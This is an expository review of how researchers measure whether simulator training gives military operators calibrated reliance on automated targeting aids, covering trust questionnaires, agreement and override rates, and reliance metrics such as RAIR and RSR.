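# Measuring whether simulator training produces calibrated reliance on automated targeting aids

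## Targeting aids, their errors and what calibrated reliance means

An automated targeting aid is software that detects, classifies or recommends targets for a human who decides what to do about them. It might draw a box around a vehicle in drone video, mark a radar track as friend, unknown or hostile, or rank sites for a commander to approve. All such aids make mistakes, so armed forces train operators, often in simulators, to follow the aid when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this calibrated reliance. Whether training appears to have produced it depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

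Armed forces already use such aids in war. The US military's Maven Smart System combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. In the US-Israel war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days this once took. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval is a safeguard only if the person giving it would have refused a bad recommendation, which the training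 is supposed to ensure.

### A friend-or-enemy task

One small task can illustrate most of the ideas in this field. An operator sees aircraft on a screen and must identify each one as friendly or enemy. The two fleets differ in wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. The aid labels each aircraft "friendly" or "enemy", and the operator has perhaps ten seconds to accept or reject the label. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave West Point cadets a similar task, but the cadets gave their own answers before they saw any advice.

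Real consoles are busier, but the choice is similar. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two American air-defence systems, the Navy's AEGIS and the Army's Patriot. Both can automatically label a radar track as friend, unknown or hostile, based on evidence such as its location, speed and response to an electronic identification query.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass and 100 of them are enemies. The target base rate, the share of observed objects that are real targets, is 10 per cent. If the aid labels one enemy in ten "friendly" and one friendly aircraft in twenty "enemy", it makes 55 errors, so its failure rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong, is 5.5 per cent. Now suppose the same aid is used in a simulator whose designer has made half the aircraft enemies to keep trainees busy.

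| | Field | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies among 1,000 aircraft | 100 | 500 |
| Target base rate | 10% | 50% |
| Enemies labelled "friendly" | 10 | 50 |
| Friendly aircraft labelled "enemy" | 45 | 25 |
| Failure rate | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| "Enemy" labels that are wrong | 45 of 135 (33%) | 25 of 475 (5%) |
| "Friendly" labels that are wrong | 10 of 865 (1%) | 50 of 525 (10%) |

The aid's failure rate differs by only two percentage points between the simulator and the field, but the share of "enemy" labels that are wrong rises from about one in nineteen to one in three. Acting on those labels almost without looking is a reasonable habit to learn in the simulator, but it is dangerous in the field. To judge the result of a training study, readers therefore need to know how often the aid's "enemy" labels are wrong, as well as its overall accuracy.

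### Four outcomes

Each label is right or wrong, and the operator either follows or rejects it. For example, an operator in the field condition might reject 33 of the aid's 55 wrong labels and 63 of its 945 right ones.

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** (945) | Correct use: 882 | False override: 63 |
| **Aid wrong** (55) | Commission error: 22 | Correct rejection: 33 |

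The bottom row gives the error detection rate, the share of the aid's errors that the operator notices and rejects: 33 of 55, or 60 per cent. The top row gives the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the operator rejects: 63 of 945, or just under 7 per cent. Those look like respectable figures. Yet this operator ends with 915 correct identifications, and would have had 945 by accepting every label unread. Errors are scarce and correct labels plentiful, so even a mild habit of second-guessing can cost more identifications than it saves. (A plain count also treats firing on a friend and letting an enemy pass as equally bad, which no air-defence commander would.)

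Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use other names for the two bad outcomes. They code following incorrect advice as automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automation, and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. These names are common but slightly unfair, because a single act doesn't establish a disposition. Following wrong advice is evidence of bias only if the operator could have known it was wrong. An operator who cannot make out the tail or the wing tip is being sensible in following an aid that is right more than nine times in ten, even though the aid will sometimes be wrong.

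In war, operators have both acted on wrong identifications by automated systems and acted against correct ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people, and Patriot was involved in a third friendly-fire incident. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of these cases the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, although its AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing.

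Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the Vincennes crew rejected the system's output, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a crew that did not seem to recognise the information at all. Both accounts fall in the same cell of the table because the four outcomes classify what a crew did, not why. But a crew that disbelieves a correct display needs different training from a crew that never took it in.

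Many aids flag only the aircraft they classify as enemies and show nothing for the rest. For aids of this type, researchers divide reliance into compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance in the narrow sense, which is taking no action because the aid is silent. An operator who fires on a friendly aircraft because the aid flagged it has made a commission error, which means following wrong advice. Overlooking an enemy because no flag appeared is an omission error. The same operator can show little compliance and much reliance in the narrow sense, or the reverse. For example, an aid tuned to raise alerts freely gives its user good reason to hesitate over alerts and to relax when it is silent. Used without a qualifier, reliance has the broader meaning of acting on the aid's output, whether or not that output is right.

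### Trust and its calibration

Much of this research builds on the account of well-placed trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that brought together work on trust between people and trust in machines. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and one has something to lose. It treats reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about the aid shape trust, and trust shapes what the operator intends to do, but workload, self-confidence and lack of time can affect whether the operator acts on that intention. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it, but not have the seconds to engage it. Conversely, an operator who doubts a label might accept it anyway because forty more tracks are waiting. A course can therefore change how trainees feel about an aid without changing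 how they use it.

Lee and See use two older terms for problems with reliance. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting capabilities it has. Misuse may result from overtrust, an attitude in which trust exceeds what the system can do. Disuse may result from distrust, in which trust falls short of what the system can do.

They then distinguish three ways in which an operator's trust can match or fail to match the aid's capability. The first, calibration in the strict sense, is the overall match between the two. On a plot of trust against capability, a well-calibrated operator falls on the diagonal.

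Resolution is how much an operator's trust changes when the aid's capability changes. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 65 per cent in haze, and half the aircraft appear in each. An operator who always treats it as 80 per cent reliable has the average right but trusts the aid too little in clear air and too much in haze. In Lee and See's terms, a large range of capability has mapped onto a small range of trust.

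Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own record. In the field example above, "friendly" labels deserve near-automatic acceptance and "enemy" labels deserve careful checking, though the same software produces both. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the aid's capability as conditions change, so it drops as soon as the haze arrives. A simulator exercise that yields one trust score and one average accuracy can test only the overall match between the two.

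When applied to reliance rather than trust, calibration means following the aid in the cases and conditions where its label is a better guide than the operator's own reading and rejecting it where it is a worse one, with some weight given to how serious each mistake would be. Matching the share of labels followed to the aid's accuracy would be the wrong goal. Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time and the operator has no evidence except its label. Following every label makes the operator right 80 per cent of the time, whereas following 80 per cent of them and rejecting the rest at random lowers that to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An operator with only the label to go on can therefore be perfectly calibrated and catch no errors, so a low error detection rate counts against the training only if the scenario gave the trainee evidence of the aid's errors.

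Measuring calibrated reliance depends on someone knowing the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration well beyond the problems it suits. It requires a way to judge whether each output is correct and a stable standard to judge it by, and many real decisions offer neither. They accept the idea for well-defined problems. The aircraft task is very well defined, because each aircraft belongs to one side or the other and whoever wrote the scenario knows which. An aid that recommends which building to strike is harder to assess, because whether the strike is lawful and worth making depends on judgments about civilians and military value that no answer key settles. Measures of calibrated reliance therefore fit identification much better than recommendation, and good scores in identifying aircraft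 are weak evidence of how someone will treat a list of recommended strikes.

### The demand for training

States have begun to ask for training against automation bias. The broadest commitment is the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States developed and states unveiled in February 2023. It is not legally binding, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. In their commentary on the declaration, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) read "military AI capabilities" as including decision support systems as well as weapons. Under paragraph G, states should train the people who use these capabilities, or approve their use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, both to support sound judgment and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

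Steene, who took part in developing the Declaration, and Jenks expect that people who understand a system's limits will be less apt to agree with it thoughtlessly. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about behaviour, and a trainee could recite an aid's limits in a classroom and still accept its next wrong label. Paragraph I of the Declaration calls for rigorous testing of the AI capabilities, but there is no equivalent for trained operators.

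Steene and Jenks add that US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior-level reviews of autonomous weapon systems, with specified exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding. The review before fielding would be a natural time to ask for evidence about operators.

UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, a different subject from targeting aids, have run into the same problem. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been negotiating a draft text, which in May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* changed this to "prevent and mitigate", alongside provisions for operator training and for realistic simulations in testing. Dropping "detect" is a pity, because nobody can show that they have prevented a bias without some way to detect it.

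The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a further version dated 5 June 2026. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. The group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the convention's member states, at a conference in November, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules.

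A defence ministry could claim to have met its duty to provide training under paragraph G with either a lecture or a simulator course in which the aid fails every third time. Its attendance records would look much the same in either case. To show that the training worked, the ministry would have to test its operators with an aid whose errors it already knows, and count how many of those errors they reject and how many correct labels they wrongly reject.

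## Trust questionnaires and what they predict

Asking trainees how much they trust an aid takes a few minutes, whereas counting how many of its errors they reject takes simulator time and a scenario with an answer key. Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025) note that the US Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI makes "warfighter trust" one of its tenets, which the department means to secure through education, training and testing. A course could appear to meet that goal by raising a questionnaire score. It is much less clear that the score predicts how trainees will treat a wrong label.

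### The main scales

The most widely used scale is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and the other seven express trust ("I am confident in the system"). Researchers who want a single score reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve. Others report separate averages for distrust and trust.

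Combining trust and distrust statements into a single score can hide differences between operators. An operator who answers 3 to every distrust statement and 5 to every trust statement scores 5. So does an operator who finds nothing suspicious in the aid and answers 1 to every distrust statement, but is lukewarm about its merits and averages about 3.6 on the trust statements.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, developed a second scale for defence testing, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) explain that until recently the defence community could learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. The developers also wanted to avoid statements that attribute intentions to simple machines, which operators had disliked in older scales.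 TOAST's nine items yield two scores, one for how well operators feel they understand the system and one for how well they think it performs.

Having two scores is useful for evaluating training because a course that teaches an aid's limits should raise the first and may justifiably lower the second, and a single average would hide both changes. But the first score measures how well people feel they understand a system, and that feeling comes easily. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave TOAST items to 418 British adults in an online study of an AI system that classifies skin lesions. These laypeople rated their understanding at 5.65 out of 7 after a briefing and 5.62 after judging fifteen of the system's predictions.

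Pilots cannot fill in a twelve-item form while flying, so some researchers repeatedly ask them for a single number instead. The Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) is a trust rating from 1 to 5 that operators enter on their own display. Scielzo and Lin (2025) tried it in an F-16 simulator for *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Both work for the training company CAE USA, which paid for the study. Their 28 participants, half of whom had a military flying background, each flew four missions against enemy air defences while directing uncrewed aircraft from a tablet. The tablet showed a confidence score for each of five tracks. A score above 80 per cent amounted to a recommendation to attack the track as a real target, and a lower score suggested a decoy. Participants could rate their trust whenever they liked, and the rating box blinked after 45 seconds.

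Trust ratings followed the aid's accuracy. They averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in the two that began with bad advice. These averages give more weight to ratings made soon after feedback. In one mission of each pair, the aid's accuracy changed partway through, but the change made no significant difference. Scielzo and Lin therefore conclude that first impressions anchor trust.

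That is plausible, and it would be worrying in an operator whose aid degrades mid-flight, but the study's design doesn't establish it. In the paper's description of the results, the mission that began well had three good recommendations out of five and the mission that began badly had two, so both the order and the number of failures changed. The paper's design table gives a different schedule for two of the missions. On either schedule, about half the recommendations were wrong, so the ratings show little about how people respond to an aid that seldom fails.

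### How well the scales hold up

Jian and colleagues started from words that people associate with trust, grouped them statistically and drew the twelve statements from the groups. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires used in research on human-robot interaction, note that the team did not report how it turned the words into statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements themselves.

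Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the original checklist skews towards positive ratings. It lists all the distrust statements before the trust statements, and this order seems to raise scores. If trainees complete the same form before and after the course, a constant bias largely cancels out. If instructors shuffle the items for only one session, the change in order can create or erase a gain in scores regardless of what trainees learned. The bias also makes a single score, such as 5.5, misleading as an absolute measure of trust.

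Researchers also disagree about whether the checklist measures one thing. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 American adults two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers clearly better than a single-factor model, so they advise against using the single score. The two-factor model still missed one of the cut-offs they had adopted for good fit.

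*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports four online studies with about 900 participants in total. It also found two factors, but its authors judged the twelve items consistent enough to average and suspect that the second factor may only be a side effect of wording some items negatively. It is sensible for a training study to report the average for each factor separately, since the two are easy to combine later.

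The same paper introduced a three-item short form covering whether respondents are confident in the AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. In tests, the short form separated good systems from bad ones much as the full checklist did, and it predicted how much people intended to rely on the system. In the two studies of the full checklist, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in those intentions.

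These are impressive figures, but participants only read descriptions of AI systems and said what they would do. The same person gave the trust rating and the stated intention, minutes apart, on the same kind of seven-point scale. The paper calls for studies of actual behaviour. Also, a validated questionnaire does not automatically remain valid when adapted. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily compromise a validated measure by altering its components, and a course that rewrites the statements to fit its own targeting aid would be making that kind of change.

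CONS has less evidence behind it. Scielzo and Lin's main evidence that it is valid, apart from its response to accuracy, is a correlation of 0.59 with an adapted version of a longer questionnaire, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) rates that longer questionnaire at 31 per cent against the database's guidelines for building a scale, and the two questionnaires could correlate because they share a fault.

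Scielzo and Lin also found that CONS was not significantly related to the accuracy of participants' identifications or to the share of recommendations they followed, although they write in their discussion that trust and performance were related. The longer questionnaire did correlate with both, at 0.41 and 0.48. But those figures pool missions with good and bad advice. Good advice makes people both more trusting and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that the more trusting pilots performed better with the same aid.

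### Comparing a score with the aid's accuracy

Judging whether trust is calibrated requires putting trust and the aid's capability on the same scale. The usual method is to convert the trust rating to a percentage by subtracting 1 from a seven-point score and dividing by 6. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time then corresponds to a rating of 6.7. An operator who circles 6 on every item scores 83 per cent and seems to trust the aid too little.

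The form does not define "not at all" as zero or "extremely" as 100 per cent. Guessing between friend and enemy is right half the time, so it would be at least as reasonable to let a rating of 1 stand for 50 per cent. The operator's 6 then becomes 92 per cent, and most of the shortfall disappears. The simple conversion can mislead badly. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, people who watched a chatbot answer easy questions correctly gave it an average trust score of 4.57. That converts to 60 per cent, which would implausibly mean that they expected it to get four answers in ten wrong.

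The result also depends on which kind of accuracy one chooses. In the earlier field example, an operator who averages 6 on the checklist looks quite different against different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Aid's figure | Equivalent rating | Operator who averages 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels that are correct | 94.5% | 6.7 | Trusts too little |
| "Friendly" labels that are correct | 99% | 6.9 | Trusts too little |
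| Enemies that the aid labels "enemy" | 90% | 6.4 | Trusts too little |
| "Enemy" labels that are correct | 67% | 5.0 | Trusts too much |

Ventura and colleagues rescaled trust scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with several measures of the skin-lesion system's performance. Scores on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in AI mostly matched the system's recall, the share of actual melanomas it caught. Ratings of trust in individual predictions matched the accuracy that participants had experienced. Whether participants were calibrated therefore depends on which trust measure and which benchmark are used. Ventura and colleagues suspect that the matches arose by chance. They found no evidence that calibration improved over the fifteen cases, but their models of its change over time did not fit reliably.

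Participants also estimated how accurate each prediction was, and these estimates correlated with trust ratings at 0.87. If people barely distinguish the two questions, that is a good reason to ask the one that has a right answer. An instructor could ask trainees how many of the next hundred "enemy" labels will be wrong, and how many of the next hundred "friendly" labels. The answers could be compared directly with the aid's known record, though they would still measure trainees' beliefs rather than their behaviour.

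### Trust and behaviour across people

A score with no fixed meaning could still be useful if people with higher scores reliably behaved differently. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence on whether trust correlates with "dependence", which is close to reliance in the broad sense of using the automation or agreeing with it. They found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low.

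An earlier version of the review drew on 14 articles about trust and dependence in general, four that varied workload and six that varied the automation's reliability. It lists 25 correlations between trust ratings and behaviour, which average 0.15 and range from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six participants. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If an instructor predicted that each trainee in the more trusting half of a large class would also be in the half that follows the aid more, about 55 per cent of the predictions would be right, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

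The correlation may be weak partly because of how trust and reliance were measured. When everyone in an experiment uses the same aid, their trust may not vary much, which weakens the correlation, as does noise in either measure. Better questionnaires and longer tests might raise it somewhat. But even a strong correlation would not help much with assessing calibration, because most of these studies counted how often people used or agreed with the automation, whether or not it was right. It would show that people who trust an aid more also follow it more, but not whether they follow its mistakes.

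Patton and Wickens looked separately at experiments that deliberately varied how reliable the automation was. In these experiments, trust and dependence rose together, but trust ratings rose about twice as fast. If both were measured from 0 to 100, a more reliable aid that raised the trust score by ten points would raise the share of outputs that people follow by only about five. The two findings are compatible because a more reliable aid can raise both trust and use across a whole group, even though the most trusting members are not the heaviest users.

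A trust questionnaire is therefore likely to exaggerate how much a course has changed trainees' behaviour. This could also falsely reassure trainers, because trainees who have watched an aid fail may report much less trust in it but still follow it almost as often as before.

A recent study of military pilots found an even wider gap between reported trust and reliance. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once in five-minute trials, with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The aviators completed the Jian checklist after each trial. Their scores did not significantly predict how long they left the automation on, or whether they switched it on, either unprompted or when the system suggested it. They were more likely to accept a suggestion when their workload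 was high, as one would expect from Lee and See's account of trust. The automation's reliability did not significantly affect its use either. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, and the automation performed parts of the flight tasks instead of labelling targets. Still, the aviators completed the standard trust checklist immediately after using the system, and their scores were not a useful guide to how they had used it.

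### An attempt to shift drone operators' trust

The same Army laboratory had earlier run a study much closer to targeting. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) wanted a dependable way to raise or lower operators' trust, so that later experiments could study what affects it. They gave 22 qualified operators of the Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle drones a 60-minute mission in the Army's own simulator. The operators' main job was to search a crowded civilian area for a high-value target. A target identification system also sent them alerts with the grid locations of enemy armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or deny each alert before it disappeared. Ten per cent of the alerts were false for eleven of the operators, and 30 per cent for the other eleven.

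After the mission, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly on the Jian checklist or on a second questionnaire about trust in computers. (The test statistic reported for the checklist doesn't match its p-value, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.) Wilson and colleagues had expected a large difference of one standard deviation, based on earlier work, but found a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations.

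The operators may have barely noticed the difference. Someone who received ten alerts while busy with another job would have seen one false alert in the better condition and three in the worse one. Or the study may have been too small. The pandemic had cut recruitment from a planned 34, and with eleven people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to count as significant. The result therefore leaves open whether tripling an aid's false alerts affects trust, but it shows that instructors can't assume a trust questionnaire will pick up such a change in a class of ordinary size.

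Wilson and colleagues did find differences on two individual statements. Operators with the better system were more inclined to say that it analysed problems consistently and that they believed it over themselves when uncertain. In a further analysis, the gap in trust was widest among the most tired operators, who had come to the simulator after a duty day of twelve hours or more. On this basis, the researchers write in their discussion that the study supports accuracy as a key factor in trust, although their abstract says that the manipulation was not effective. The abstract's conclusion is better supported, because two statements picked from two long questionnaires may differ by chance, and the fatigue analysis spread 22 people over six groups.

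The researchers recorded how operators used the system, including how often they clicked on its suggested targets, but the report omits these figures, which would have been the most useful result. The operators with more false alerts may have checked more carefully without feeling less trust, or they may not have changed their behavior at all.

### What questionnaires are good for

Low cost, the usual argument for questionnaires, is a weaker argument in a simulator because the software can log every label a trainee accepts or rejects. The main expense is writing scenarios in which the aid's errors are known, and a questionnaire avoids it only by not testing how trainees respond to those errors.

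Trust questionnaires are easier to defend for the period before an aid first fails. Suppose an aid has been right all morning and two operators have followed every label. One checked each label against the aircraft's wings and tail, and the other checked none. Their acceptance records are identical and there are no errors yet to detect, but a questionnaire might tell the operators apart. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available measures, describes self-report as the usual way to learn what people expect of a system before they have used it. Those expectations have less effect as people gain experience, which is a reason to give the questionnaire early.

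This defence works only if stated expectations predict something that matters later, such as how carefully operators check. There is a little evidence that they do. The earlier version of Patton and Wickens's review also reported an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, mostly measured by eye movements, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. That correlation is about twice as strong as the one between trust and use, and checking is how an operator catches a rare error. But the average comes from only two experiments, with 35 and six participants. A third study, in which people had to click for more information, found a positive correlation, and including it halves the average.

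Less encouragingly, Ranes and colleagues found that a questionnaire about aviators' general readiness to trust automation, completed before they used the simulator, predicted their later scores on another questionnaire, the checklist, but not their use of the automation. None of these studies tested the defence directly by asking operators what they expect of an aid and then checking whether the most confident ones are more likely to miss its first error. Until someone does, an early questionnaire is a reasonable way to decide whom to watch more closely, but a poor basis for declaring anyone ready.

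Suppose trainees average 4.5 on the checklist before a simulator course and 5.5 after it. If a comparable group that didn't take the course stayed at 4.5, the course probably changed how trainees feel about the aid. That can be worth knowing, especially if they arrived determined to ignore the aid. But the change may not last. In a training experiment by Sauer and colleagues, differences in trust between groups disappeared after training.

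Whether the rise in trust is good depends on how the aid performs in the field. In the earlier example, "enemy" labels were far less reliable in the field than in the simulator, so trainees who came to trust them more would be more dangerous. Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure calibrated reliance on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and they point out that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. This can happen even when the trainee and the aid have both misread the same aircraft.

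A fall in trust is just as hard to interpret. Some trainees may have learned to doubt "enemy" labels in particular, as they should in the field, while others may have come to distrust the aid altogether. Both groups can give the same score, but the second is likely to reject correct "friendly" labels as well.

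## Agreement, switching and override rates

The simplest figure that instructors can take from a simulator's log is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the operator's final answer matches the aid's. The override rate is the share in which the two differ. Both rates are easy to calculate because they don't require an answer key, but for the same reason instructors can't use them to tell whether the operator was right to agree.

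Suppose an aid labels 10,000 aircraft and is right 98 per cent of the time, so 200 labels are wrong. A careful operator catches half the errors and rejects 1 per cent of the correct labels. A careless operator rejects 2 per cent of all labels at random, without looking at the aircraft.

| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected (of 200) | 100 | 4 |
| Correct labels rejected (of 9,800) | 98 | 196 |
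| Agreement rate | 98.02% | 98.00% |
| Override rate | 1.98% | 2.00% |
| Error detection rate | 50% | 2% |
| False override rate | 1% | 2% |
| Correct identifications | 9,802 | 9,608 |

An instructor who saw only the agreement rates couldn't distinguish the two operators. Both rates match the aid's accuracy almost exactly, so both operators would pass a test in which calibrated reliance means following the aid as often as it is right. Overall accuracy is only a little more useful, because it distinguishes the careful operator from the careless one but doesn't distinguish the careful operator from a third who accepts every label unread and gets 9,800 right.

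Agreement also rises when the aid becomes more accurate, even if the operator ignores the aid. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001), 91 students viewed 226 slides with aids that were right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. If a student never consulted the aid, was right on 80 per cent of slides in a two-choice task, and made mistakes unrelated to the aid's, the two would agree on 56 per cent of slides with the worst aid and 74 per cent with the best. A researcher might mistake this increase for growing reliance.

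The remedy is to split each rate by whether the aid was right. Over 226 slides, aids as accurate as those three would make about 90, 57 and 23 errors, enough to see how people respond when the aid is wrong. An aid that was right 98 per cent of the time would make only four or five errors, which is too few.

Override rates should also be split by whether the advice was correct. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 30.5 per cent of an AI system's advice. Correct advice accounted for 20.8 of those percentage points and wrong advice for 9.7, so about two overrides in three were mistakes. More detailed interfaces raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. Because roughly three-quarters of the advice was correct, a score that pooled the two would have risen. A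 simulator course could easily have the same effect, and its instructors would report better reliance even though trainees were catching fewer errors.

### Asking for an answer first

The error detection rate and the false override rate avoid that problem, but they don't show why an operator followed a wrong label. The operator may have abandoned a correct reading after seeing the label, or may have already misread the aircraft in the same way. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this distinction ethically and practically important. To observe it, they use a design from research on human advice in which people answer, see the advice and then answer again.

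*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch rate as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. The rate excludes cases of initial agreement because a person who already agreed with the system gives no clear sign of relying on it.

The operator in the earlier field example rejected 33 of the aid's 55 wrong labels and 63 of its 945 right ones. Suppose the console had asked for a reading before it showed each label, with these results:

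| First reading | Aid's label | Aircraft | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 36 | 33 kept, 3 switched |
| Wrong | Right | 126 | 63 kept, 63 switched |
| Right | Right | 819 | All kept |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | All kept |

The operator and the aid disagreed about 162 aircraft, and the operator switched on 66 of them, a switch rate of 41 per cent. That figure still mixes good switches with bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces in this form:

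RAIR = ΣCAIR ÷ ΣCA

RSR = ΣCSR ÷ ΣIA

CA is the number of cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIR is the number of those in which the person switched to the advice. IA is the number of cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CSR is the number of those in which the person kept their answer. For this operator, RAIR (CAIR ÷ CA) is 63 ÷ 126, or 50 per cent, and RSR (CSR ÷ IA) is 33 ÷ 36, or 92 per cent.

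The operator has an RSR of 92 per cent but an error detection rate of only 60 per cent, because RSR leaves out the 19 aircraft that the operator and the aid both misread. The aid caused only three of the operator's 22 commission errors by overturning a correct reading. Warnings about automation bias would do little to prevent the other 19, but practice at recognising tails and wing tips might help a lot. A course could miss its trainees' main weakness if it reports only RSR, or misdiagnose it if it reports only the error detection rate.

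Schemmer and colleagues also point out that judging advice case by case makes sense only if some of the aid's errors are systematic, so that people can learn to recognise them. Otherwise, if the aid is better than the operator on average, the operator should follow every label, which gives a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 collected a first answer, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates, neither of which measures whether reliance was appropriate. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers report responses to good and bad advice separately, while others combine them into a sum or a ratio.

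Studies can use the same name for different measures. Thirteen of the 22 studies reported "over-reliance". If this means the share of wrong advice that people follow, the operator above scores 22 out of 55, or 40 per cent. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis instead define it as the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the same operator scores 3 out of 162, or 2 per cent. A ministry comparing two training courses by their over-reliance scores would first need to check the denominators. It should also be careful about borrowing a pass mark from this literature, since 20 of the 22 studies tested laypeople or crowd workers and few followed how reliance develops over time.

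### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR show which mistakes an operator makes, but not how much better the operator could have done with the evidence available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's first answer and the aid's, and picks whichever is more likely to score well. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the aid. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one, and a person's can be higher or lower.

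They want a new measure because the usual ones can contradict each other. Many experiments find that people with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests people rely on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes, most of the loss often comes from accepting bad advice, which suggests people rely on it too much.

Suppose 40 of the 162 disagreements in the field example occur in clear air, where the operator's first reading is right 34 times. The other 122 occur in haze, where the aid is right 120 times. The ideal policy is to keep the first reading in clear air and take the aid's label in haze.

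| | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| The operator's actual result (B) | 915 |
| Best result with the operator's reliance level (Rᵐ) | 919 |
| Always following the aid (R₀) | 945 |
| Ideal policy (R) | 973 |

The second row holds the operator to 66 switches but spends them all in haze, where they do the most good. Guo and colleagues then split the operator's shortfall of 58 identifications into two parts, each divided by the 28 that the ideal policy adds to the aid alone:

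Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) = 54 ÷ 28, or about 1.9

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = 4 ÷ 28, or about 0.1

This operator chooses well which labels to accept but accepts far too few, and needs to become more willing to follow the aid. Another operator might switch on the right number of labels but choose them badly, and would need to learn when the aid fails. The method also works with a score that penalizes some mistakes more than others.

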